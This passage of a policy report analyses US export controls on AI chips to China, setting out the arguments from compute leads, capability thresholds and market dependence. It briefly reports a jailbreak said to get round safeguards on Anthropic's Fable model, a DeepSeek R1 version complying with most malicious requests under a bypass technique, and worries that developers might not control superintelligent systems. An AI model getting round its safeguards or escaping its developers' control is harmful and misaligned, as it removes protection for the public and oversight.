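The December 2024 rules extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips in layers next to the processor so that data moves faster. CSIS reports that HBM raised the rate of data access from 25 gigabytes a second to 3,350. The Bureau restricted memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. CSIS describes this as a ban on HBM2E, an improved second-generation version, and everything newer. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI chips depended on memory from Samsung.

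The same December package extended American jurisdiction to chipmaking machines built abroad, in some cases because they contained a single American chip, and added 140 companies to the Entity List. Memory speed matters especially for running finished models, so officials had apparently come to value using AI at scale as well as training it. Oddly, CSIS says the memory controls aim to keep China "at least two generations behind", which is how officials used to describe the sliding scale.

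In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration went furthest with a worldwide licensing system, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries | A national allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, with larger amounts for approved data-centre operators |
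| China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |

A buyer in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without the chips counting towards its country's allowance. American cloud companies with a global authorisation had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. The framework also required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

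Counting chips in every country makes sense only if compute anywhere can help a rival, through smuggling or rental. The counting also suggests that officials had accepted quantity as the main thing to control. The exemption for small orders is harder to reconcile with smooth returns, under which a country with little compute gains the most from its first chips. It fits better with the belief that AI chips become dangerous mainly in large clusters. The national allowances were also small compared with the leaks in the existing system. RAND estimates that TSMC, deceived by a front company, had made about 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips, with computing power equal to roughly a million H100s, which is about 20 times a national allowance.

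Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Bureau, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The controls on China stayed in place, though the administration later approved sales of the H20 and H200.

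### The case for a lead without a limit

One argument for keeping the largest possible lead is that growth compounds. An economy that grows 4 percent a year instead of 3 is about 10 percent larger after a decade, and some of the extra output can pay for more chips and research. If AI raises growth even modestly, a country that uses more of it each year pulls further ahead, and a lead today is worth more than the same lead later. A policy that waited for a particular danger before restricting chip exports would give up the growth in the meantime.

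Supporters also point to uncertainty about the future. Sacks told Congress in 2019 that nobody can know in advance which specific technologies will prove crucial to national security. The same is true of the abilities of AI models. Officials in 2022 could not have said whether cyberattack, weapons design or automated research would matter most. All of them depend on compute, so restricting compute gives some protection against each without officials having to predict which will matter most.

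The argument for the largest possible lead holds even if returns have a threshold, provided that nobody knows where it lies. Suppose the threshold C* is somewhere between 1 and 1,000 units of compute, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. If the United States has 10 units and China has 1, the chance that C* falls between them is one in three. If chip sales raise China to 3 units, the chance drops to 17 percent. Within that range, each halving of Chinese compute adds ten percentage points to the chance that only the United States has the decisive capability, so a wider lead is always somewhat better. This result depends on knowing nothing about C*. An official with good evidence that the threshold lay near 5 units would do better to concentrate on keeping China below 5.

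In a 2025 RAND commentary, Lennart Heim argues that total compute could matter even when Chinese models are as good as American ones. He expected China to match American models that year but said this would not mean the controls had failed. American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models, so a country with far less can still put enough into one flagship project. Similarly, a manufacturer with few production lines can make one excellent product, but it can't make that product in volume while developing several others.

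Suppose a leading model takes 1 unit of compute to build, and the United States has 10 units while China has 2. Both countries can build the model, but afterwards the United States has 9 units left and China has 1, so the American advantage in available compute grows from 5:1 to 9:1. The remaining compute determines how many companies can compete at the frontier, how many experiments they can run and how many people can use the results. Heim compares running AI systems to "virtual employees". A country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many, some of whom would work on AI research itself. He adds that weaker chips also become a bigger handicap as training runs grow, because matching a cluster of 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's best chips.

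The size of the American advantage is less certain than the argument implies. The ratio is roughly 10:1 in the commentary's text but 6.4:1 in its chart, where the United States has 77 percent of compute and China has 12. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the controls, cites estimates of a five-fold advantage. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, these ratios correspond to leads of seven to ten months.

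Heim's argument also means that strong Chinese models don't show that export controls have failed. The controls would have to be judged by other evidence, such as a shortage of AI services in China or a small number of companies able to build leading models. Triolo lists seven leading Chinese developers of AI models, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which suggests that China has room for more than one flagship project, though some of the seven may be well short of the frontier. He also points out that China's AI plan aims for 90 percent integration of AI into the economy by 2030, and argues that larger numbers of less advanced chips will be "good enough" for much of that work. If he is right, ten times the compute will not bring ten times the economic benefit.

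### When the next restriction costs too much

Under smooth returns, extending a lead always brings some benefit, however large the lead already is. At 15-fold yearly growth, doubling the compute ratio adds about three months to the time lead, whether the ratio goes from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 16:1 to 32:1. But each doubling is likely to require broader restrictions and do more harm than the last. Refusing to sell the newest chips is relatively simple, while going further meant restricting memory, then machines made abroad, then sales to most of the world. If the harm keeps rising while the benefit stays the same, the next restriction will eventually do more harm than good. The goal of keeping the lead "as large as possible" doesn't account for this harm, so officials can't use it to decide where to stop.

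Triolo writes that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls. He cites New York Fed research that found significant costs for the American companies making the restricted technologies. These companies fund research from sales, and CSIS notes that American firms had about half of the world's chip revenue, with China as the largest single market. The largest harm Triolo lists is retaliation. In April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and for magnets, which American missile guidance systems need. He attributes this to the chip controls, but Beijing introduced the requirement two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the chip controls can't be the only cause.

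Longer lists also weaken enforcement. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025), an interview in Texas National Security Review, the political scientist Jennifer Lind discusses CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its partners restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. As CoCom's list grew, the rules became harder to enforce and members had more reason to defect. Gates had met the same problem at the CIA. Allies matter at least as much now, since Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese companies make many of the goods in question. According to CSIS, American officials conceded in October 2022 that their unilateral controls would lose their effect over time unless other countries joined.

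Defenders can answer that the policy always had limits. Chhabra's tests ruled out controls on technologies that China could copy or buy elsewhere, and the administration gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix one-year licences to keep their Chinese factories running. This is a fair reply to the charge that officials would restrict anything, but it leaves open how far they should restrict technologies that pass the tests, as AI chips easily do.

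They also dispute the costs. American Compass points out that Nvidia has repeatedly described itself as sold out, so each chip sold to China is one fewer for American customers. While that lasts, the controls cost Nvidia little revenue, and refusing a sale to China leaves more computing power for the United States as well as less for China. The argument is weaker for companies that make chipmaking equipment, and it would no longer hold if supply caught up with demand.

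Defenders' best evidence for keeping as large a lead as possible is what happened when officials did less. Shell companies evaded the 2015 ban on Xeons, and the A800 and H800 kept Chinese developers supplied for a year. Industry leaks in July 2024 gave Chinese firms months to stockpile memory before the December rules. RAND calls the record "too little, too late", and CSIS concluded in 2022 that half measures had failed for a decade. Defenders can add that being too loose is the worse mistake, because officials can lift a control that proves too strict but can't recall chips already in Chinese data centres. Critics doubt that an overly strict control is so easy to undo, since a customer who has switched to a Chinese supplier may never come back.

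These replies justify going further than Washington did in 2022, but they don't establish how far. Regular evaluation could help determine that, and January 2024 testimony published by CNAS (2024) recommended that Congress require it for new kinds of export control. Evaluators could estimate how many months of lead a restriction adds and how much it costs American companies. To compare the two, they would also need to know what the government intends to do with the extra months.

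## Denying the chips needed for a decisive capability

A longer lead over China is worth most if AI is close to a capability that would change the balance of power. Someone who believes it is close will judge export controls by whether China has enough chips to build such an AI when the United States first can. A ten-month lead in ordinary chatbots might bring little advantage, but the same lead could matter enormously if it began once American developers had automated AI research.

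### A date and a number of chips

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one version of this argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to leading American ones in some respects and reportedly cost less to train. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use compute more efficiently. Amodei replied that efficiency doesn't reduce demand for chips, because companies put whatever they save into training smarter models.

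He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have that many chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more talent and money to military uses. If China didn't have them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

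Amodei also writes that more training compute brings "smoothly better results". In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Capability rises smoothly in this example, but the advantage it brings jumps when a model can do all of a research project instead of most of it, because thousands of copies can then run without a human researcher.

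Amodei thought controls could keep China below the necessary number even though they had not stopped DeepSeek, which reportedly had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, including the H100 and the H20, worth about $1 billion. He argued that buyers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips may be physically difficult to smuggle. But Chinese companies have since had two other routes to chips on roughly that scale that did not require smuggling them across a border. Huawei obtained silicon equal to roughly a million H100s by deceiving TSMC, and the US government approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 chips to Chinese companies.

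Three months after the essay, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the US government to keep the worldwide licensing system it was about to abandon. Anthropic estimated that "powerful AI" might emerge by 2027 and give the first nation to develop it "a decisive strategic advantage". It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots.

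The submission says that the window for export controls is "now—not later", because controls have the most effect while American chips are much better than Chinese ones, and because delay would give smugglers time to bring in chips through third countries. Both reasons also make sense if returns are smooth, but the 2027 date makes them far more urgent. Starting a control a year late loses some of the lead if returns are smooth, but the control may achieve nothing if returns have a threshold.

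A year later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two possible outcomes for 2028, when the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. In the first, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, closed off overseas data centres, tightened equipment controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China can't match a model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models trail by a few months, and China makes up the difference by deploying them faster.

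Anthropic illustrates the stakes with Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Instead, Firefox's makers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. A lead of a few months could be enough for this kind of repair work.

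The 2026 paper also warns against calling the competition a race, because the word suggests a finish line where one side wins. This is hard to reconcile with the "decisive strategic advantage" of a year earlier. If the contest continues indefinitely, any single date matters less, and the argument for controls becomes more like the argument for the largest possible lead. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, which is a reason to look for independent support for its claims. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as articles of faith.

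### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a different reason for wanting a lead when AI becomes decisive. In Situational Awareness, he predicts that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring a military advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. But he expects the transition to superintelligence to be dangerous for whoever goes first, because developers may be unable to trust or control systems more capable than they are.

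A lead would give them time to deal with this. They could delay for six months to test a system, or move much of their compute from making models more capable to making them safe. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A country two years ahead could do this and still be ahead, while one that is two months ahead would probably rush for fear of being overtaken.

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a country with a 4:1 compute advantage over its rival could pause for six months and finish level. To pause that long and still finish six months ahead, it would need a 15:1 advantage. A country that wants to use its lead for safety therefore needs a much larger advantage than one that only wants to arrive first.

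A lead over China doesn't guarantee that anyone will pause, because American companies also compete with one another. Anthropic argues that a close race with China would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. A wider lead would ease that pressure but not the domestic competition, so the government might have to require a pause.

Anthropic also says that China's developers currently take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by a US government centre, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is some evidence that it matters who reaches a decisive capability first, but such tests measure resistance to misuse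 and are little guide to whether a developer could control a superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner himself doubts that chip controls can secure the lead. He thinks chips made with China's 7-nanometre process would be good enough, and that electricity will limit the largest clusters more than chips will. In the past decade, China has built roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He worries more about theft, because a spy who copied the weights of a finished American model would take China past the threshold without a training run. China would then need only enough chips to run the copy.

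### Enough chips for one laboratory

A central point of Barath Harithas's CSIS paper on the competition for AGI is that China could pool its chips for one developer. He considers national totals misleading, including his own projection of 14.3 million accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China, because China needs only one laboratory that can match the best American one. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require a country to have as many warheads as its rival.

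Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and by the time Harithas wrote, the American company xAI had a cluster of about 100,000 in Memphis. He believes China can already build a cluster of that size and might keep up as American laboratories move to 300,000 or 500,000 chips, though in one passage he raises the figure to a million. He expects China to fall behind once a single model requires millions of chips, possibly by 2030, because a mix of smuggled, export-grade and Chinese-made chips would no longer be enough.

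The table shows how much of each country's projected total a single cluster would take up. The last row uses 3 million chips to illustrate "millions".

| Chips in one cluster | Share of China's 4.6 million | Share of America's 14.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 500,000 | 11% | 3.5% |
| 1 million | 22% | 7% |
| 3 million | 65% | 21% |

China could devote 2 percent of its chips to one project with almost no disruption, but devoting 65 percent would mean taking chips from nearly every other company and service.

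These shares count all chips equally, which overstates what China can do. About 1.9 million of its 4.6 million chips were H20s or a similar model. If all 1.9 million were H20s, their combined TPP would equal only about 285,000 H200s. China would need almost 12 million H20s to match 500,000 of Nvidia's B300s. Harithas's claim about the next generation of clusters is therefore doubtful if American laboratories fill them with the newest chips. His projection also assumed H20 deliveries that the licence requirement of April 2025 made uncertain.

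Other evidence supports him. His count leaves out smuggled chips and chips Chinese companies rent abroad. The chips Washington has since approved would also help a large project far more than the H20s did. If they were all H200s, they would have about three times the processing power of the 1.9 million H20s. Imports like these could decide whether China reaches the necessary scale because Huawei, according to an analysis Anthropic cites, produces only 4 percent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026.

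China also launched a National Unified Computing Power Network in 2022 to share computing power across the country, as a grid shares electricity. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10^20 operations a second. That equals only 75,000 H100s at the speed CSIS assumes for the chip, fewer than xAI had in Memphis. Harithas suspects that Beijing may have chosen a modest target to avoid provoking Washington. He adds that China could hide a large cluster at an aluminium smelter or near a hydroelectric dam, where heavy use of electricity is normal. He also says the United States might discover a major advance one or two years late. Officials who waited for signs that China was near the threshold could easily miss it.

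### Limits on clusters and rented chips

If Harithas is right, the average quality of the chips China buys matters less than how many a single developer gets. A licensing officer could therefore cap the number of chips each buyer and its affiliates receive, or deny licenses for the networking equipment that connects chips into large clusters.

Such conditions are hard to enforce inside China. Once the chips have arrived, Chinese companies can resell them and the government can order their owners to combine them, so the only reliable limit on a Chinese cluster is the total number of chips in the country. A policy aimed at large clusters therefore still needs to cap that number.

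American officials have more control over chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The government responded to this kind of arrangement with the November 2026 rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule would bring protections for remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments.

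The rule follows the logic of threshold returns in several ways. It counts linked data centres together, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run among them. National Law Review says that chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owner starts serving Chinese customers on a large scale. According to The Vanguard USA, operators who already do so have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule exempts the systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media. That exemption makes sense if the concern is a large training run, but under smooth returns it would leave useful compute uncontrolled.

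The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This restricts ordinary buyers in five countries to stop some chips from reaching China, and it resembles the broader approach of seeking the largest possible lead.

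The limit for each site, about 750 H200s, is less than a hundredth of the 100,000-chip cluster that Harithas thinks China can already build at home. The rule can therefore stop Chinese companies from renting a large cluster abroad, but it doesn't restrict clusters inside China. Better methods of distributed training would weaken it further. Harithas reports that Chinese developers may already train models across several data centres, although doing so at the largest scale would require new ways to coordinate chips that finish their work at different times.

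### Licences for models instead of chips

In June 2026, the US government briefly restricted access to two AI models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5, the company's most advanced model, or Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

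The letter gave no details of the security concern. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that supposedly gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

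On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

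The legal basis was uncertain. Lawfare explains that the Bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public comment. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a user's prompt "releases" a model, because the user never sees its weights. It adds that the letter cited a provision on military intelligence users from a few countries, while the order applied to nearly all foreigners. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the order.

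A control on a model can do several things that a chip control cannot. Officials restricting chips must guess, months or years ahead, how much compute a dangerous ability will require, but officials can test a finished model for that ability before restricting it. The order took effect within hours and did not affect Anthropic's other models, whereas a new chip control does nothing about chips already in China. A model control can also reach users who own no chips, and it could make distillation harder by cutting off the outputs that a Chinese developer would copy.

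Controls on access to American models cannot stop China from training an equivalent model of its own. Someone who expects a decisive threshold therefore has reason to want chip controls too, which would delay the Chinese model while model controls keep Chinese users from renting the American one.

R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only at physical chokepoints, where inspectors can track goods by serial number. This objection is strong for models whose weights anyone can download, but weaker for a model that runs only on servers its developer controls, as the speed of the June shutdown showed. The larger problem was that Anthropic had to cut off every customer to exclude the foreign ones. The two sides also disagreed about what the model could do even though they could test it, so there is little reason to think officials could predict the same ability from a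 count of chips.

### A threshold that nobody can locate

Amodei's "millions of chips" is an estimate for an AI that nobody had yet built. Harithas defines critical mass as whatever the leading American laboratories are using. That amount rises each year as American clusters grow, while the compute needed for any given capability falls as algorithms improve. A country could therefore fall further behind the leading laboratories and still reach a decisive capability.

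Officials who don't know how much computing power a decisive capability requires can impose controls early and leave a wide margin. But the wider the margin, the more the policy resembles one aimed at the largest possible lead. It stays narrower only if officials are willing to exempt some chips, such as those sold to small buyers or used in systems that recommend products.

Denial also works only for a time because algorithms improve. Suppose the decisive capability requires 3 million chips when American developers first reach it, and China's largest cluster has 500,000 of the same quality. If better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, China reaches the capability in about twenty months. Anthropic cites figures showing that the compute used to train Chinese models has tripled each year since late 2021. If the Chinese cluster also grew at that rate, China would need only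 about ten months.

Anthropic responds to this objection by arguing that compute and algorithms can't be separated. Its 2026 paper describes better algorithms as "both a function and a multiplier of compute", because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to them. Anthropic also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that Chinese laboratories might need up to four times as much compute as American ones for the same result. If it lasted, a fourfold handicap would add about fifteen months to the twenty-month delay in the example. It may not last, because Chinese developers can copy published methods and distil American models. These replies are therefore reasons to expect a longer delay, but not a permanent one.

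A temporary delay can still be enough if the government finishes its repairs or safety tests in that time, or if the capability lets AI improve itself quickly, which Amodei and Aschenbrenner think is possible.

### A rival that expects to be locked out

A country that believes its rival is about to gain a lasting advantage has a reason to act first. China could try to steal the model, sabotage American data centres, or abandon safety precautions to develop the capability sooner. Situational Awareness makes a similar point about treaties, arguing that if being months behind could mean being behind for good, each government will fear that the other is about to break the agreement. It concludes that only a healthy American lead can be relied on, but a Chinese government watching that lead grow would have the same fear.

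Anthropic replies that an overwhelming advantage in AI would deter aggression, and that China would be more willing to cooperate on safety with a country well ahead of it. This may be true once the advantage exists, but the most dangerous time is just before, when China can see the threshold approaching and can still interfere. Anthropic could answer that a close race is dangerous too, because it would give both sides reason to rush.

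A government can also try to make being behind less frightening. Amodei writes that controls should prevent military dominance without denying China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Aschenbrenner points to nuclear technology, where the United States offered help with peaceful uses in exchange for promises not to build bombs. Chips are poorly suited to such an offer because the same chips can serve a hospital or a weapons programme. Access to American models would be easier to limit to peaceful uses, but China would then depend on a service that Washington could cut off within hours, as it did in June 2026.

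## Selling more chips because extra compute brings limited advantage

People who think AI is improving slowly see chip controls as expensive for what they achieve. Some of them believe returns to compute are flattening, so more chips would give China only slightly better models. Others believe countries gain from AI mainly by using it in offices, factories and armed forces, and much less by owning the best model.

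In the earlier example of flattening returns, a sale that tripled China's compute reduced the US lead by about four points on a scale of 100. In return, American companies earn revenue and keep customers who might otherwise go to Huawei, and Beijing may make concessions in trade talks. The bargain looks good as long as China is on the flat part of the curve.

Some people who want strict controls also support the view that use matters most. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, writes that the contest with China "has no end date" and that discovering things first is not enough if others deploy them faster. He cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that productivity keeps rising only if inventions spread through the whole economy. Sullivan thinks the Soviet Union failed at this during the Cold War. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026)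 adds that small models become more valuable as people adopt them for particular jobs, even if they were built without the most advanced chips. If so, China could get much of the benefit of AI without the newest American chips.

### The Brookings argument

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes the fullest case for selling more chips on the grounds that returns to compute are flattening. It starts from the principle that an export control must preserve a large enough advantage to justify the damage it does to other American interests, including American companies' position in world markets. The size of that advantage depends largely on whether superintelligence is near.

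Brookings takes this question from an essay by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems for the US government. The essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, and Kritik Bakis republished it that year as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Segal makes a similar connection in *The AI Balance of Power*. He writes that many leaders of AI companies expect more compute to keep producing better models at a predictable rate, and that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and transform geopolitics.

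Brookings accepts that strict controls might once have made sense if superintelligence was close and required high-end chips that only the United States had. Delaying China by a few years would then have let American companies reach it first and gain a permanent advantage. This is what this report calls an argument from threshold returns, and Brookings thinks it led to the tighter rules of October 2023 and the worldwide licensing system of January 2025.

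By February 2026, Brookings judged that neither condition held. It said that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs, and that future progress would come from useful applications such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5, a model with similar coding abilities, using only Chinese chips. Leading models had become so alike that analysts including Mary Meeker called them commodities, which customers choose by price and ease of use.

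If no decisive capability is near, the drawbacks of export controls matter more. American suppliers lose the top end of the world's biggest chip market, and Chinese chipmakers take their place. Brookings therefore supports looser licensing but would keep the conditions the administration had attached, such as checks on buyers to prevent military use.

Later results have challenged the claim that progress had stalled. Benchmark scores kept rising, and within two months Anthropic had released Mythos Preview.

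Even if progress had stopped, the similarity of leading models would still be poor evidence about what more compute would bring, because companies with similar amounts of compute and similar methods will build similar models whether returns are smooth or flattening. GLM-5 better supports a different claim, that a country with fewer or weaker chips can catch up.

Sullivan and Feldman ask three separate questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or hit limits, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The table gives their view of export controls for the case where China is racing.

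| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them | Controls still buy time, but are nearly useless if China has good chips of its own |
| AI hits limits | Controls remain valuable for slowing China | Controls bring less benefit and in extreme cases could hinder the spread of American AI |

On this view, the absence of superintelligence is a reason not to impose the strictest possible controls, but officials would still want substantial ones unless catching up is also easy. The success of GLM-5 and DeepSeek therefore supports the Brookings case more than its claim about a plateau does.

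### Making China depend on American chips

Trump administration officials have mostly defended chip sales on other grounds. In July 2025, as the administration prepared to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software used to run AI on them. Programmers who have written code for Nvidia's chips must redo some of it to switch to Huawei's, so each year of sales makes switching harder. Quartz reports that Lutnick also wanted the chips sold to China to stay "one step ahead" of Chinese ones, so that China would keep buying them.

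David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, gave a similar defence the same day. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said that the United States should take market share from Huawei but should not sell China its latest chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about other countries too, saying that Huawei must not build a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's infrastructure projects in emerging markets (Fortune, 2025).

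Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). His company had a lot of money at stake. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments in the quarter when officials blocked the H20. It expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, about twice its research and development spending in the earlier quarter.

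Even so, Nvidia's revenue in the quarter of the block was 69 percent higher than a year earlier. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that when Washington restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, Colette Kress, Huang's interim successor, said a backlog of orders would keep the rule from reducing total revenue. This supports American Compass's point that lost sales to China cost Nvidia little while demand exceeds supply. However, a backlog does not stop Chinese customers from switching to Huawei for good.

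An official can accept the dependence argument without any view on returns to compute, but the argument fits poorly with flattening returns. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if losing American chips would hurt China, so a threat to cut off sales is weak if more compute brings China little. If more compute brings a lot, the threat is strong, but China also gains a lot from the chips it buys in the meantime. With his plan to stay one step ahead, Lutnick is trying to find a chip that is good enough to keep Chinese customers but too weak to help them much.

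Beijing did not want its companies to depend on foreign chips and had been trying for years to move away from them. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting and told large technology companies to halt H20 orders. The remark gave Beijing another reason to refuse foreign chips.

### Chips as a bargaining counter

Lutnick also presented the H20 as part of a trade for magnets made with the rare earths that Beijing had restricted in April 2025. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters in a report carried by GDN Online. An official could make this trade whatever their view of the returns to compute, if the magnets were worth more to the United States than the AI lead it gave up.

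But in such a trade, the chips keep working for years after delivery, while China can stop exporting minerals again at any time. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that in November 2026, China's suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, and its Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures against the new chip rule.

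Washington also had things other than chips to offer. Under the truce of November 2025, Beijing agreed to suspend restrictions on rare earths in return for lower American tariffs. The American Conservative notes that the deal included no concession on the most advanced AI chips.

Chatham House criticizes both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as "a geopolitical prize" that Washington can withhold or trade away. It thinks both overestimate how long chips will remain a chokepoint, since smugglers get around controls and developers find ways to do more with less compute. Bargaining also makes policy unpredictable. The Trump administration relaxed controls on the H200 while Congress was considering a bill to tighten enforcement, and governments and companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan had to plan without knowing which approach would last.

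Chatham House wants the United States and its allies to combine several kinds of control rather than sell chips freely. These include limits on the compute available for training powerful models and checks on who uses those models through the cloud. A rival would find this combination harder to get around than chip controls alone.

### From the H20 to the H200

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement, which Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a regulatory filing, also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fast memory and connections make the H20 more useful for running models and building clusters than its low TPP suggests.

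The administration kept the H20 out of China for about three months. In mid-July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would come soon. Lutnick played down the reversal by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. The administration later proposed taking 15 percent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from China.

In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could then produce. In a second letter, sent in August, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed comparing exports with Chinese chips instead of American ones. Companies could sell chips at most slightly better than the best China makes in commercial quantities, and a separate limit would apply to China's total compute. The "fourth best" defence is weak because it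 leaves out the comparison with Chinese chips. A chip's rank among Nvidia's products shows how far Chinese buyers would be behind American ones, but not how much the sale would add to what they could buy at home.

Nvidia next wanted to sell the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips. It was half of a B300, with one piece of silicon instead of two, which would give it about 1.8 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the B30A would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. The American Conservative pointed out that Chinese companies could buy two at a time, since the B30A also cost half as much as a B300.

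The White House refused to allow it in November 2025. Trump said that he would keep the most advanced chips for American use only. Huang responded that China "will win" the AI race, partly because subsidised electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient domestic chips and stay competitive.

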